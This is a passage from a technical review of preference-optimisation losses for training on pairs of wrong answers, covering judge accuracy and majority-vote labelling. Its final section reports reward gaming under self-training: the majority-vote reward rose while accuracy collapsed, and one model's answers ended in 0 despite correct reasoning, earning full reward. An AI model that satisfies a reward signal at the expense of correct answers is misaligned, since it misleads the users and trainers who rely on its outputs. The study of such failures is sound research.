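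$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\frac12\right)\right)^2$$

where $P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ is a positive constant. The gradient moves each answer's log-probability towards its target. Answers that win more than half of their comparisons should gain probability, and the others should lose it.

A less wrong answer can therefore have a target above or below its starting probability, depending on the answers it is compared with. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, half the time, and the wrong answers A, B and D, ordered from least to most wrong, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time. If ties count as half a win, A has a win rate of 0.4, so SPPO lowers its probability. If the trainer first discards the correct answers, as Yao and colleagues did to build their wrong-over-wrong pairs, the comparison no longer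 includes A's losses to C, which show that the model can do better. A's win rate among the remaining answers is 0.8, so SPPO raises its probability.

SPPO may also overstate small differences, because a preference model could assign a probability near 1 to one failed attempt beating a nearly identical one. *S-SPPO* (2026) describes SPPO's targets as uncalibrated and adjusts them for how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

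Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's logarithm by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho_c-f\beta\rho_r\big)\right]$$

The gradient is the same as DPO's, except that the push on the rejected answer is multiplied by $f$ and the common weight is slightly different. If both log-probabilities fall by 1, $\rho_c-f\rho_r$ changes by $f-1$. With $f=0.5$ it falls by 0.5, which increases the loss, so the loss penalises displacement. In DPO, where $f=1$, the same fall in both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged.

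DPO-Shift tends to leave a smaller gap than DPO between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues show that, after one training step, the chosen answer's log-probability under DPO-Shift minus that under DPO is $1-f$ times a quantity that is positive when raising one answer's probability would also raise the other's. For a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, this quantity was positive on 71.4% of pairs from UltraFeedback, while the corresponding quantity for the gap was negative on 81.7%. Failed attempts at the same problem are likely to be similar enough for this trade-off to apply. DPO-Shift would then preserve more of the wrong chosen answer's probability and separate that answer less clearly from the worse one.

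The formula also holds for $f$ above 1, where the trade is reversed. With $f=2$, lowering both log-probabilities by 1 reduces the loss. This might suit pairs in which both answers should become less likely, although it would also intensify the squeezing effect.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, make the direction of the chosen answer an explicit choice. Their example is a dataset in which the chosen answers tend to score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. A model whose own answers score 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen answers more likely. About 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they trained. They therefore offer two losses:

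$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\rho_c)+\sigma(\beta\rho_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{down}}=\sigma(\beta\rho_c)-\sigma(\beta\rho_c-\beta\rho_r)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and each effect weakens as the probability moves away from its starting value. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the chosen answers are better than the model's own. APO-down is for chosen answers that are worse than the model's own. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more.

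At the first step of training, APO-down's two gradient terms for the chosen answer cancel, so the loss only pushes down the rejected answer. It starts to push down the chosen answer too as the gap between them opens. With $\beta=0.1$, once the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have fallen by 5 and 25, the loss pushes the chosen answer down about 1.25 times as hard as the rejected one. If the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen half as far as the rejected one's, the loss doesn't push it in either direction, and if it has fallen further than that, the loss pushes it up.

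In the four-answer example, APO-zero is lowest when A has all the probability, and APO-down is lowest when neither A nor B has any. Losses that depend only on the gap, such as DPO and IPO, also allow both wrong answers to fall to zero probability but don't require it. APO-down still doesn't distinguish C from D, because the pair contains no information about either.

The distinction between the two losses applies to wrong-over-wrong pairs because a wrong answer can still be better than the model's usual one. If the model usually proposes the route of length 11, the route of length 8 is an improvement, and the rule of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues is to use APO-zero. If the model usually finds the route of length 5 and produced the other two by chance, the rule is to use APO-down. The same pair can therefore require different losses for two models, or for one model before and after training.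 D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that future work could use a reward model to choose the loss for each pair. In their own experiments, each loss tended to do best on the kind of data it was designed for, but they did not select pairs in which both answers were wrong.

### A repair for displacement can teach an error

The four-answer example makes it possible to compare these losses directly. Suppose a loss pulls A up with strength $a$ and pushes B down with strength $b$. With independent logits, C's log-probability changes at the rate

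$$\frac{d\log\pi_C}{dt}=b\,\pi_B-a\,\pi_A+(b-a)\Big(\pi_C-\sum_i\pi_i^2\Big)$$

where $t$ measures training time. If $a=b=1$, this reduces to $\pi_B-\pi_A$, the rule for DPO. The table gives the rate at the first step for the two starting points from the previous section. The signs matter more than the exact sizes, because the losses scale their steps differently.

| Loss | Pull on A | Push on B | C's rate if A leads (A 0.40, B 0.30) | C's rate if B leads (A 0.10, B 0.60) |
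|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | +0.50 |
| DPO with an equally strong likelihood term | 2 | 1 | −0.40 | +0.62 |
| ORPO with $\lambda=0.1$ | about 1.1 | 0.06 or 0.23 | −0.31 | +0.22 |
| DPO-Shift with $f=0.5$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.20 | +0.31 |
| DPO-Shift with $f=2$ | 1 | 2 | +0.10 | +0.88 |
| APO-down | 0 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.38 |

When A is the more common error, every loss that strengthens the pull on A relative to the push on B makes C fall faster than under DPO. When B is more common, a likelihood term helps C at first, because the probability that A gains comes mainly from B. The help is temporary because the term pulls A's probability all the way to 1. APO-down raises C in both cases, but when A is more common, A initially rises twice as fast as C. This is because A was already the most probable of the remaining answers, so the squeezing effect raises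 it most until the push on A outweighs that effect.

The argument against adding a likelihood term is that it counters displacement whether the chosen answer is right or wrong. If the answer is wrong, the term helps keep its probability from falling, and a strong term trains the model to repeat the error.

Weakening the pull towards the wrong chosen answer solves only part of the problem, because training can also lower the correct answer's probability through shared parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0. Of 60 comparisons, 50 are between the two worse answers. DPO gives the best answer a probability of 0.21, the middle one 0.47 and the worst 0.32, and IPO and DPO-Positive rank the answers in the same order. The reported probabilities fit a model with a single parameter, which raises the middle answer's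 logit by as much as it lowers the best answer's. In such a model, learning to prefer the middle answer to the worst one also lowers the best answer's probability. With 10 comparisons of each kind, DPO ranks the best answer first, with a probability of 0.48. A dataset made up only of wrong-over-wrong pairs would have no comparisons to counteract this effect.

One argument for a likelihood term is that wrong answers often contain correct steps. The route of length 8 might begin with the same links as the route of length 5 before taking a wrong turn. A likelihood term raises the probability of those first links. DPO may not, because if the rejected route also starts with them, the increase from the chosen route and the decrease from the rejected route cancel.

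This helps only if the gain in the opening outweighs the harm at the wrong turn. Suppose the model produces the correct opening with probability 0.5 and then continues correctly with probability 0.2, so it finds the shortest route 10% of the time. If imitation raises the first probability to 0.8, accuracy improves only if the second stays above 0.125. But the term also raises the probability of the wrong turn, which tends to lower the second probability. If the model already produces the correct opening 90% of the time, even a perfect opening improves accuracy only if the second probability stays above 0.18. The reply is therefore strongest when the model often gets early steps wrong that the chosen answer gets right.

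The case for imitating a wrong chosen answer is also stronger when answers can be partly right. If eight of a biography's ten claims are true and the model usually manages six, imitating it may well improve the model. But a single invalid step can ruin a proof, however many good steps come before it. Trainers could apply the likelihood term only to the steps before the first error, but they would need a judge that can find that error without a reference answer.

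A small likelihood term might still be worthwhile to protect against incoherent text, since displacement can also move probability to answers worse than both members of the pair. Choosing better pairs is an alternative that, unlike a likelihood term, does not train the model to imitate the chosen answer. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, removing pairs of very similar answers prevented harm from displacement more effectively than adding an SFT term.

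### Noisy labels are a different problem

Some modified losses allow for mistakes in the labels. Robust DPO assumes that the two answers have been swapped with a known probability $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ the loss with the labels reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

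Averaged over the random swaps, this equals the DPO loss on the true labels, because the contributions from the reversed order cancel. The gradient has the same direction as in DPO, but its weight is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta u)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta u)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the weight starts at 0.83 and falls towards 0.33 as the gap grows, whereas in DPO it starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero. The correction gives every pair more weight to make up for the swapped pairs, which move the model in the wrong direction.

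Label smoothing, sometimes called conservative DPO, adds the loss for the original pair and the loss for the swapped pair, with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, instead of subtracting one from the other. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta u)-\varepsilon$, which reaches zero at a finite gap and is negative beyond it, similar to IPO. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the gap stops growing at about 13.9.

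Neither correction addresses the fact that the chosen answer is wrong. A preference for the route of length 8 over the route of length 11 is correctly labelled, so even a perfect noise correction would leave it unchanged. Both losses still depend only on the gap, so they protect the correct answer no more than DPO does.

They could still help if judges often misorder wrong answers, but a single value of $\varepsilon$ poorly fits pairs that differ in difficulty. Under the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, a labeller would misorder routes of length 8 and 11 about 5% of the time and routes of length 8 and 9 about 27%. A correction set for the average error rate would be too strong for the first pair and too weak for the second.

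## A proof that the gap between two weak teachers can help a better student

Weak-over-weaker pairs also have noisy labels, because the stronger of two weak models does not always give the better answer. Geng and colleagues prove that such labels can still improve a student that is more accurate than both models. Their proof concerns logistic regression, a far simpler model that answers yes-or-no questions by checking whether a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero.

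### The student, the teachers and the loss

Each question is a vector $x$ of $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. A fixed vector $\theta^*$ of length one determines the correct label, which is 1 if the inner product $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A model is another vector $\theta$. It gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)$, so its answers depend only on the direction of $\theta$. Its strength is the cosine of its angle to the true parameters, and this determines its accuracy:

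$$\alpha=\frac{\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle}{\lVert\theta\rVert},\qquad \text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\alpha}{\pi}$$

A cosine of 1 means perfect accuracy, and a cosine of 0 means the model does no better than a coin toss.

The student $\theta_0$ has strength $\alpha_0$, and two fixed teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, have strengths $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$. For every question, the stronger teacher's label $y_c$ is chosen and the weaker teacher's label $y_r$ is rejected, whether or not either is right. Both teachers can be weaker than the student.

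The loss is a stripped-down preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

Unlike DPO, the loss in the proof has no reference model and no weight that shrinks as the gap grows. At its first step DPO gives every pair the same weight, so its average update has the same direction as the update from this simpler loss. After that the directions can differ, and the proof covers only the simpler loss.

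### Why the update follows the difference between the teachers

The gradient of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is $(y-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle))\,x$. When we subtract the rejected label's gradient from the chosen label's, the $\sigma$ terms cancel, leaving $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. The student therefore moves along $x$ if the chosen label is 1 and the rejected one is 0, moves the opposite way if the labels are reversed, and doesn't move if the teachers agree.

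The questions that a teacher labels 1 fill the half of the space centred on that teacher's own direction, so by symmetry their average points in that direction. Averaged over all questions, the update is therefore proportional to

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The inner product of $v$ with $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive however weak the teachers are. Even teachers with accuracies of 45% and 40%, both worse than guessing, would give an update with a positive component along $\theta^*$.

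However, $v$ also has a component at right angles to $\theta^*$, which comes from the teachers' errors. Let $e_v$ be that component, and let $e_0$ be the corresponding component of the student after rescaling it to length one. A small step along $v$ improves the student if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term measures how much the update would amplify the student's existing errors. It can be negative, in which case the teachers' errors happen to correct the student's.

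The proof follows the student along the straight line $\theta_0+\lambda v$, where $\lambda$ measures how far it has moved. At $\lambda=0$ the student's cosine changes at the rate $\kappa/\lVert\theta_0\rVert$, so accuracy rises at first if $\kappa$ is positive. A bound on the curvature then guarantees a gain of order $\kappa^2$ if training stops early enough. Real training averages over small batches, so the student drifts off the line. Geng and colleagues show that if the batch size is proportional to $d$ and the learning rate is small enough, the student probably stays close enough to the line to keep at least half of the guaranteed gain.

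### A student at 80% with teachers at 70% and 60%

In the case that Geng and colleagues use as an illustration, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Their angles to $\theta^*$ are 36°, 54° and 72°, with cosines of about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The useful signal is

$$(0.59-0.31)(1-0.81^2)\approx0.096$$

Suppose we pick the teachers at random from all models with these accuracies. Their errors then point in random directions, and in a space of many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, while the useful signal stays at 0.096. For a student of length one, the condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

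$$d>1+\frac{2\,\alpha_0^2\,(\sin\omega_c+\sin\omega_r)^2}{S^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

Here $S$ is the useful signal, and $\omega_c$ and $\omega_r$ are the teachers' angles to $\theta^*$. For 90% of teacher pairs ($\delta=0.1$), the threshold is about 1,600 dimensions, which Geng and colleagues round up to 2,000. This bound is cautious, since about 65 dimensions are enough if we treat the overlap as normally distributed. The threshold is higher for a better student, rising to about 480,000 for a student at 95% accuracy with the same teachers.

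When the teachers' errors are perpendicular to each other, the questions divide as follows.

| Chosen label | Rejected label | Share of questions | Effect on the student's component along $\theta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 27% | increases |
| wrong | right | 17% | decreases |
| right | right | 43% | none |
| wrong | wrong | 13% | none |

Among the pairs that change the student, 17 of every 44 (about 39%) have the preference backwards. Learning can still succeed because the correctly ordered pairs outnumber the backwards ones.

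### Why training too long hurts

Even when the condition holds, the improvement is temporary if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's. The next table shows this case for a student of length one.

| Distance moved, $\lambda$ | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.015 (where the proof stops) | 80.07% |
| 0.076 (the best point) | 80.2% |
| 0.157 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 71% |
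| no limit | 57% |

Early on, the useful component of the update adds directly to the student's alignment with $\theta^*$. The teachers' errors are perpendicular to the student's own, so by Pythagoras's theorem they lengthen its total error only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. This increase is negligible for small $\lambda$, but it soon overtakes the useful component as $\lambda$ grows. With unlimited training, the student ends up pointing along $v$, and nothing remains of its original parameters. More data would not prevent this, because it reduces the batch noise but not the teachers' errors.

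The gain of 0.2 percentage points is small, and imitation can do better in this setting. If the student imitated only the stronger teacher and stopped at the best point, it would reach 81.8%, because mixing two models with unrelated errors dilutes the errors of both. If it kept imitating to the end, it would fall to the teacher's 70%. The random-teacher case therefore shows that preference tuning can help, but not that it beats SFT stopped at the best point.

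### When the errors line up

In two dimensions, a model can err to either side of $\theta^*$, so we can write its error as a positive or negative angle. Suppose the student is at +36°, the stronger teacher at +54° and the weaker one at −72°. The accuracies are the same as before, but $v$ now points to +81°. The harmful overlap is 0.84 and the useful signal is 0.096, so $\kappa$ is about −0.74 and the condition fails. Training turns the student towards +81°, and its accuracy falls from 80% towards 55%. The weaker teacher errs on the opposite side from the student, so moving away from that teacher increases the student's error.

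If the weaker teacher is instead at +72°, its accuracy is still 60%, but the difference $v$ points to −27° and $\kappa$ is about +0.16. The student turns from +36° through 0°, where its accuracy would be 100%. Even with unlimited training, it would end at −27° with an accuracy of 85%. Imitating the stronger teacher could only make the student worse, since +54° is further from the truth than +36°. All three models err in the same direction and the weaker teacher errs most, so moving away from it corrects the student's error.

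This second arrangement better illustrates why a preference pair might teach more than its chosen answer does. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors in this way, but if they do, they differ from the random teachers for which the condition almost certainly holds in high dimensions. Having billions of parameters does not guarantee a positive $\kappa$, and nobody can compute $\kappa$ without knowing $\theta^*$.

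### Two wrong labels are the same label

With only two possible labels, two wrong answers to the same question must be identical. Then $y_c-y_r=0$, and the pair contributes no gradient. In the worked case this happens on 13% of the questions. The student learns only from pairs in which exactly one label is right. The theorem therefore concerns teachers that are weak on average and does not cover wrong-over-wrong pairs.

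That limit matters because both answers are often wrong in practice. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared the answers of seven weak-over-weaker teacher pairs with reference answers, on reasoning tasks and on tasks where the model searches for information. Exactly one of the two responses matched the reference answer in only 17.6% to 23.6% of cases, and in most of the preference pairs both were incorrect. When only one matched, it was the larger model's response 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks and about two thirds of the time on reasoning tasks. A proof about binary labels could at most explain learning from that minority of pairs. It also cannot explain the small gains from pairs of incorrect solutions that Lee, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Decomposing the Delta* (2026).

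### What a proof for many answers would have to assume

Suppose a model describes each answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and scores it by $\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, with a softmax over all the answers. Under the same simple loss, a step of size $s$ on the less wrong answer A and the more wrong answer B adds $s\,(\phi_A-\phi_B)$ to the parameters. The score of the correct answer C then changes, relative to A's score, by

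$$s\,\langle\phi_C-\phi_A,\ \phi_A-\phi_B\rangle$$

C gains on A only if this is positive, which means the features must change in broadly the same direction from B to A as from A to C.

If the only feature of the routes of length 5, 8 and 11 is the reward from the first section (0, −3 and −6), the inner product is $3\times3=9$, and learning to prefer 8 to 11 also teaches the model to prefer 5 to 8. If each answer has its own feature, as in the earlier example with four independent logits, the product is −1 and A gains on C. A feature that C shares with B but not with A, such as a correct opening link, also counts against C. To extend the theorem, one would have to assume that the helpful features outweigh the others across many questions, and that the remaining differences between A and B do not amplify the student's own errors.

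Recent theory puts much of this into its assumptions. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, model the choice of the next token, where there are many options. They write each model's distribution as a mixture:

$$p_i=\alpha H_i+\beta_iG+\gamma_iB$$

Here $G$ covers tokens that raise the student's chance of reaching a correct answer, $B$ those that lower it, and $H_i$ neutral wording. All the models share the same $G$ and $B$, and a stronger model puts more weight on $G$. Every good token is then more probable under the strong teacher than under the weak one, so comparing the two teachers identifies it. This setup is relevant to wrong-over-wrong pairs because a wrong answer can contain good tokens. But it assumes that the strong teacher increases the probability of every good token by the same factor, which is much of what a proof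 would need to establish.

Hou and colleagues also assume that the student is better than the weak teacher and worse than the strong one. If the student were better than both, the comparison between the teachers would still have the right sign, but the selection rule would pick no good tokens, because it requires the strong teacher to give a token more probability than the student does. Their proposition covers only which tokens the rule selects, and does not prove that training on them improves accuracy.

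*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) gives a performance guarantee for DPO on pairs built from a weak model's attempts at a task. It assumes that the attempts cover enough of the task and that the pairs are informative, so it doesn't show when a pair of failures is informative. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) extends the theory of learning from weak supervision to a nonlinear student, but its setting has one teacher and binary labels.

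*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a bound on how often a learned reward puts two answers in the right order. The bound is stronger when the true gaps between answers are large and the comparisons connect the answers well. It applies to pairs from the same distribution as the training comparisons. If the training comparisons never include a correct answer, the bound cannot show that the model will rank a correct answer above the less wrong of two wrong ones.

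The assumption that the teachers' errors are random is also doubtful for text. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider surface features, such as bullet points, that have nothing to do with quality. If the chosen model uses a feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model with probability $p_r$, then guessing the preference label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

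$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 70% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones have bullet points, the guess is right 75% of the time, however large the dataset. The student can therefore lower its loss by learning to use bullet points. Curci and colleagues show that drawing answers from a varied pool of models replaces this fixed gap with an average over many pairs of models. The average gap is zero if bullet point use is unrelated to quality, but not if stronger models tend to use more bullet points.

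## Ordering wrong answers without a reference answer

Choosing the stronger teacher's answer, as in the previous section's proof, doesn't work when both answers come from the same model. Wrongness proxies require a reference answer, so without one the trainer needs another way to estimate which answer is less wrong. Yao and colleagues tested five such methods on questions with reference answers, so they could check each method's ordering against the proxies.

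### Five ways to rank two wrong answers

The wrong answers came from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which each answered every question ten times. The questions covered shortest paths, biographies, the three-blank puzzles (from the Knowledge Crosswords benchmark) and multiple-choice commonsense. For the commonsense questions, the proxy is a plausibility score from another model.

Two of the methods need no judge. The first ranks longer answers higher, on the theory that detailed reasoning gets closer to a solution. The second ranks answers higher if they appear more often among the ten samples, which does not work for biographies because no two are identical.

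A third method is to prefer the answer with the higher log-probability under a language model. The log-probability is summed over tokens, not averaged, so this method tends to favour short answers.

In pairwise judging, a judge reads both answers and picks the more correct one. The order of the answers often affects the judge's choice, so Yao and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and keep the verdict only if the same answer wins both times.

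In the last method, the judge reads five answers together and grades each from 0 to 5 in whole numbers. A margin filter then keeps only the pairs with the largest differences in grade, either the top half or the top tenth. Grading ten wrong answers takes two prompts, whereas comparing all 45 pairs in both orders takes 90.

Accuracy averaged 55.3% across methods and judges, compared with 50% for guessing. The table gives overall accuracy for the methods that allow a margin filter. For the methods without grades, the margin is the difference in length, frequency or log-probability.

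| Method | Judge | All pairs | Top half by margin | Top tenth by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 48.9% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| Frequency | none | 32.8% | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Token probability | Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| Grades | Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| Grades | GPT-3.5 | 33.5% | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| Grades | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.8% | 58.1% | 63.3% |
| Grades | GPT-4o | 39.3% | 64.1% | 70.9% |

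Ordering wrong answers by length is no more accurate than guessing, even when one answer is much longer than the other. GPT-4o's grades are the best signal, but only after heavy filtering, and about three in ten of the remaining pairs are still in the wrong order. Showing GPT-4o five answers together instead of one per prompt helped only a little, raising its accuracy on the top tenth of pairs from 71.0% to 72.3% on two of the tasks.

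### What the filters discard

Without a filter, GPT-4o's grades appear to do worse than guessing, because Yao and colleagues count ties as errors and ties are common with only six possible grades. All the answers are wrong, so a judge asked to grade correctness could reasonably give them all a zero. Accuracy in the table is 39.3% on all pairs and 64.1% on the top half, so it must be about 14.5% on the bottom half. That is so far below chance that most of those pairs are presumably ties. The training procedure drops ties, so the unfiltered figure understates the quality of the labels used in training.

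The margin filter also discards correct labels, however. Of every 100 pairs, the half with the largest margins contains about 32 in the right order and 18 in the wrong order. The top tenth contains about 7 in the right order and 3 in the wrong order. Tightening the filter from the top half to the top tenth therefore removes about 15 wrong labels and 25 correct ones. Wrong answers are easy to produce, so a trainer can replace the lost pairs by sampling more, but the filter will still remove the close comparisons.

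In pairwise judging, dropping the verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped positions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.2% to 62.4%. About 59.8% of its verdicts stayed the same. If these figures describe the same pairs, the dropped verdicts were right about 47% of the time, which is close to chance, so dropping them lost almost no information.

Weaker judges did much worse on this test. Only 28.6% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts and 12.8% of GPT-3.5's passed. A judge choosing at random would agree with itself on half of the pairs, so these two must often have chosen by position. Even after the filter, their accuracies were only 53.3% and 53.6%.

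### Where judges go wrong

Knowledge Crosswords records how many blanks each answer gets right, so it can show which pairs of wrong answers a judge can order. On the top tenth of pairs by margin, GPT-4o ranked answers with two correct blanks above answers with none 82.9% of the time, and above answers with one 86.7% of the time. But it ranked answers with one correct blank above answers with none only 52.9% of the time.

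The same breakdown includes comparisons between a wrong answer and one with all three blanks right, where GPT-4o's accuracy reached 95.8%. These pairs provide no evidence about how well it ranks wrong answers against each other. Yao and colleagues include them when they report that accuracy rises with the difference in correct blanks. Without these pairs, accuracy still rises, but less steeply.

GPT-4o could therefore recognise a nearly right answer, but could barely rank mostly wrong ones. The models would mainly produce answers of the latter kind on a task far beyond their ability.

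Judges are also less accurate at ordering their own wrong answers. On the top tenth of pairs, averaging the four tasks equally, GPT-4o ordered 69% of Llama 3 8B's pairs and 72% of GPT-3.5's correctly, but only 52% of its own. Yao and colleagues, who average differently, report the drop as 21.1% for grades and 19.7% for pairwise verdicts.

GPT-4o may do worse on its own errors because the questions it still gets wrong are harder. Yao and colleagues counter that Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, ordered 65% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly. However, much of Llama's advantage over GPT-4o comes from Knowledge Crosswords, where GPT-4o made few errors. The accuracies there are mostly multiples of 20%, which suggests that each is based on only about five pairs. Without that task, GPT-4o scores 56% on its own pairs and Llama scores 60%. GPT-4o still does worse on its own errors than on those of other models,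 but there is little evidence that a weaker judge would do better.

Accuracy also falls on harder tasks. Yao and colleagues tried a wider set of graph problems, such as finding the maximum flow through a network, and chess puzzles with four moves to choose from. The judges solved about 20% of the graph problems and 46% of the puzzles. On the tenth of pairs with the largest differences in grade, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 54.1%. This was no better than its accuracy on the top half (54.6%), so a large difference in grade was no longer a sign of reliability. Pairwise judging with the swap was slightly more accurate, at 56.8%.

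This fits what Yao and colleagues found on the main tasks, where judges ordered wrong answers better if they were good at the task themselves and worse if they were confident in their own answers. The judges are models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better on the same questions. But even the best available judge is weak on tasks that the best available models can't do.

### What the judge can see

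Sometimes a trainer can order two wrong answers without a reference answer or a judge. In a shortest-path problem, for example, a short program can compare a route of length 8 with one of length 11 without error by adding up the links. GPT-4o's grades ordered between 58% and 68% of shortest-path pairs correctly, depending on which model wrote the answers, even on the top tenth. A trainer would do better to give the judge the program's result or to use that result instead of the judge.

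*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also suggests that what a judge sees matters more than which judge is used. The paper varied the information given to judges on seven benchmarks, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer.

The same study had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that was not given the material the answers had to respect. The system ended up worse than it started at question answering and instruction following, and its instruction following declined further with each round of revision. This experiment tested revision rather than preference training, but it shows that feedback from a poorly informed judge can be worse than no feedback.

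A reference answer does not completely solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges false reference answers and told them to grade against these. The judges often failed to do so when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. Real reference answers are seldom false, so the test is artificial. Still, it suggests that a judge which firmly learned a wrong answer in training may keep grading by it even when given the correct one.

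### Frequency as a label

A model's own votes can replace the judge entirely. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sample $k$ solutions to each problem and group them by final answer. A solution with the most frequent answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least frequent answer becomes the rejected one, provided that the winner has enough votes. If the two answers have $V_c$ and $V_r$ votes, the pair has the weight

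$$w=\frac{V_c-V_r}{k}$$

The loss is DPO plus a likelihood term on the chosen answer, both multiplied by $w$, so a lopsided vote counts for more than a close one.

The method assumes that wrong solutions rarely agree. Suppose that five of eight attempts at the shortest-path problem give the route of length 8, two give the route of length 5 and one gives the route of length 11. The method then prefers 8 to 11, which is the right order, with a weight of 0.5. If two attempts give length 11 and only one gives length 5, the method prefers 8 to the correct answer, 5, with the same weight. This can happen on a hard problem, where the correct answer may well be the rarest.

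The assumption held up well on the benchmarks that Prasad and colleagues used. They used Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well votes predict correctness. The correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On all three benchmarks, votes ranked a wrong answer above a right one less often than a reward model did, though they produced more ties.

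This result is compatible with the 56% accuracy that Yao and colleagues found for frequency, because Prasad and colleagues compare answers that may be right or wrong, while Yao and colleagues compare only wrong ones. An answer can be common because it is right or because the model often makes a particular mistake. Only the second reason applies to wrong answers, and a frequent mistake need not be close to the right answer.

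The vote threshold partly protects against such mistakes. On MATH, with no effective threshold, Prasad and colleagues obtained 6,700 pairs, and the chosen answers were right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. When they required half of the votes, 1,800 pairs remained and the difference rose to 57 points. Requiring 70% raised it to 68 points but left fewer than 700 pairs. Training worked best with the 50% threshold.

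The threshold improves the labels mainly by removing problems that the model cannot solve. Before training, the model's most frequent answer was right on 18% of MATH test problems, so without a threshold roughly four in five chosen answers would be wrong. When the threshold was half of the votes, at least 57% of the chosen answers were right. Most of the resulting pairs therefore have a right answer as the chosen one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. This helps to explain why training on these labels came within a percentage point of training on labels from reference answers on both mathematics benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, most of the improvement was on easy puzzles.

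Frequency is an awkward label for the remaining wrong-over-wrong pairs because it always makes the more common error the chosen answer. In the four-answer example, when the more common error was the chosen answer, DPO lowered the correct answer's probability from the start and adding a likelihood term lowered it faster, although shared parameters could reverse the effect.

### When agreement becomes the goal

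Training on votes makes a model's answers to the same question agree more often. Prasad and colleagues saw the share of votes for the winning answer rise after each round, partly because the models had become more accurate and partly, they suspect, because the models' answers had become less varied. They stopped after two rounds because a third added less than one percentage point.

Longer training can make the model worse. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that this reward eventually jumped while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. For a single problem, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, so a wrong answer that starts as the most likely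 one stays that way.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0 as its final answer to a question about a sugar solution and to another about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and $\tau_0/k$, but every sample ended in 0 and so earned the full reward. A vote threshold would not catch the error, because the vote is unanimous.

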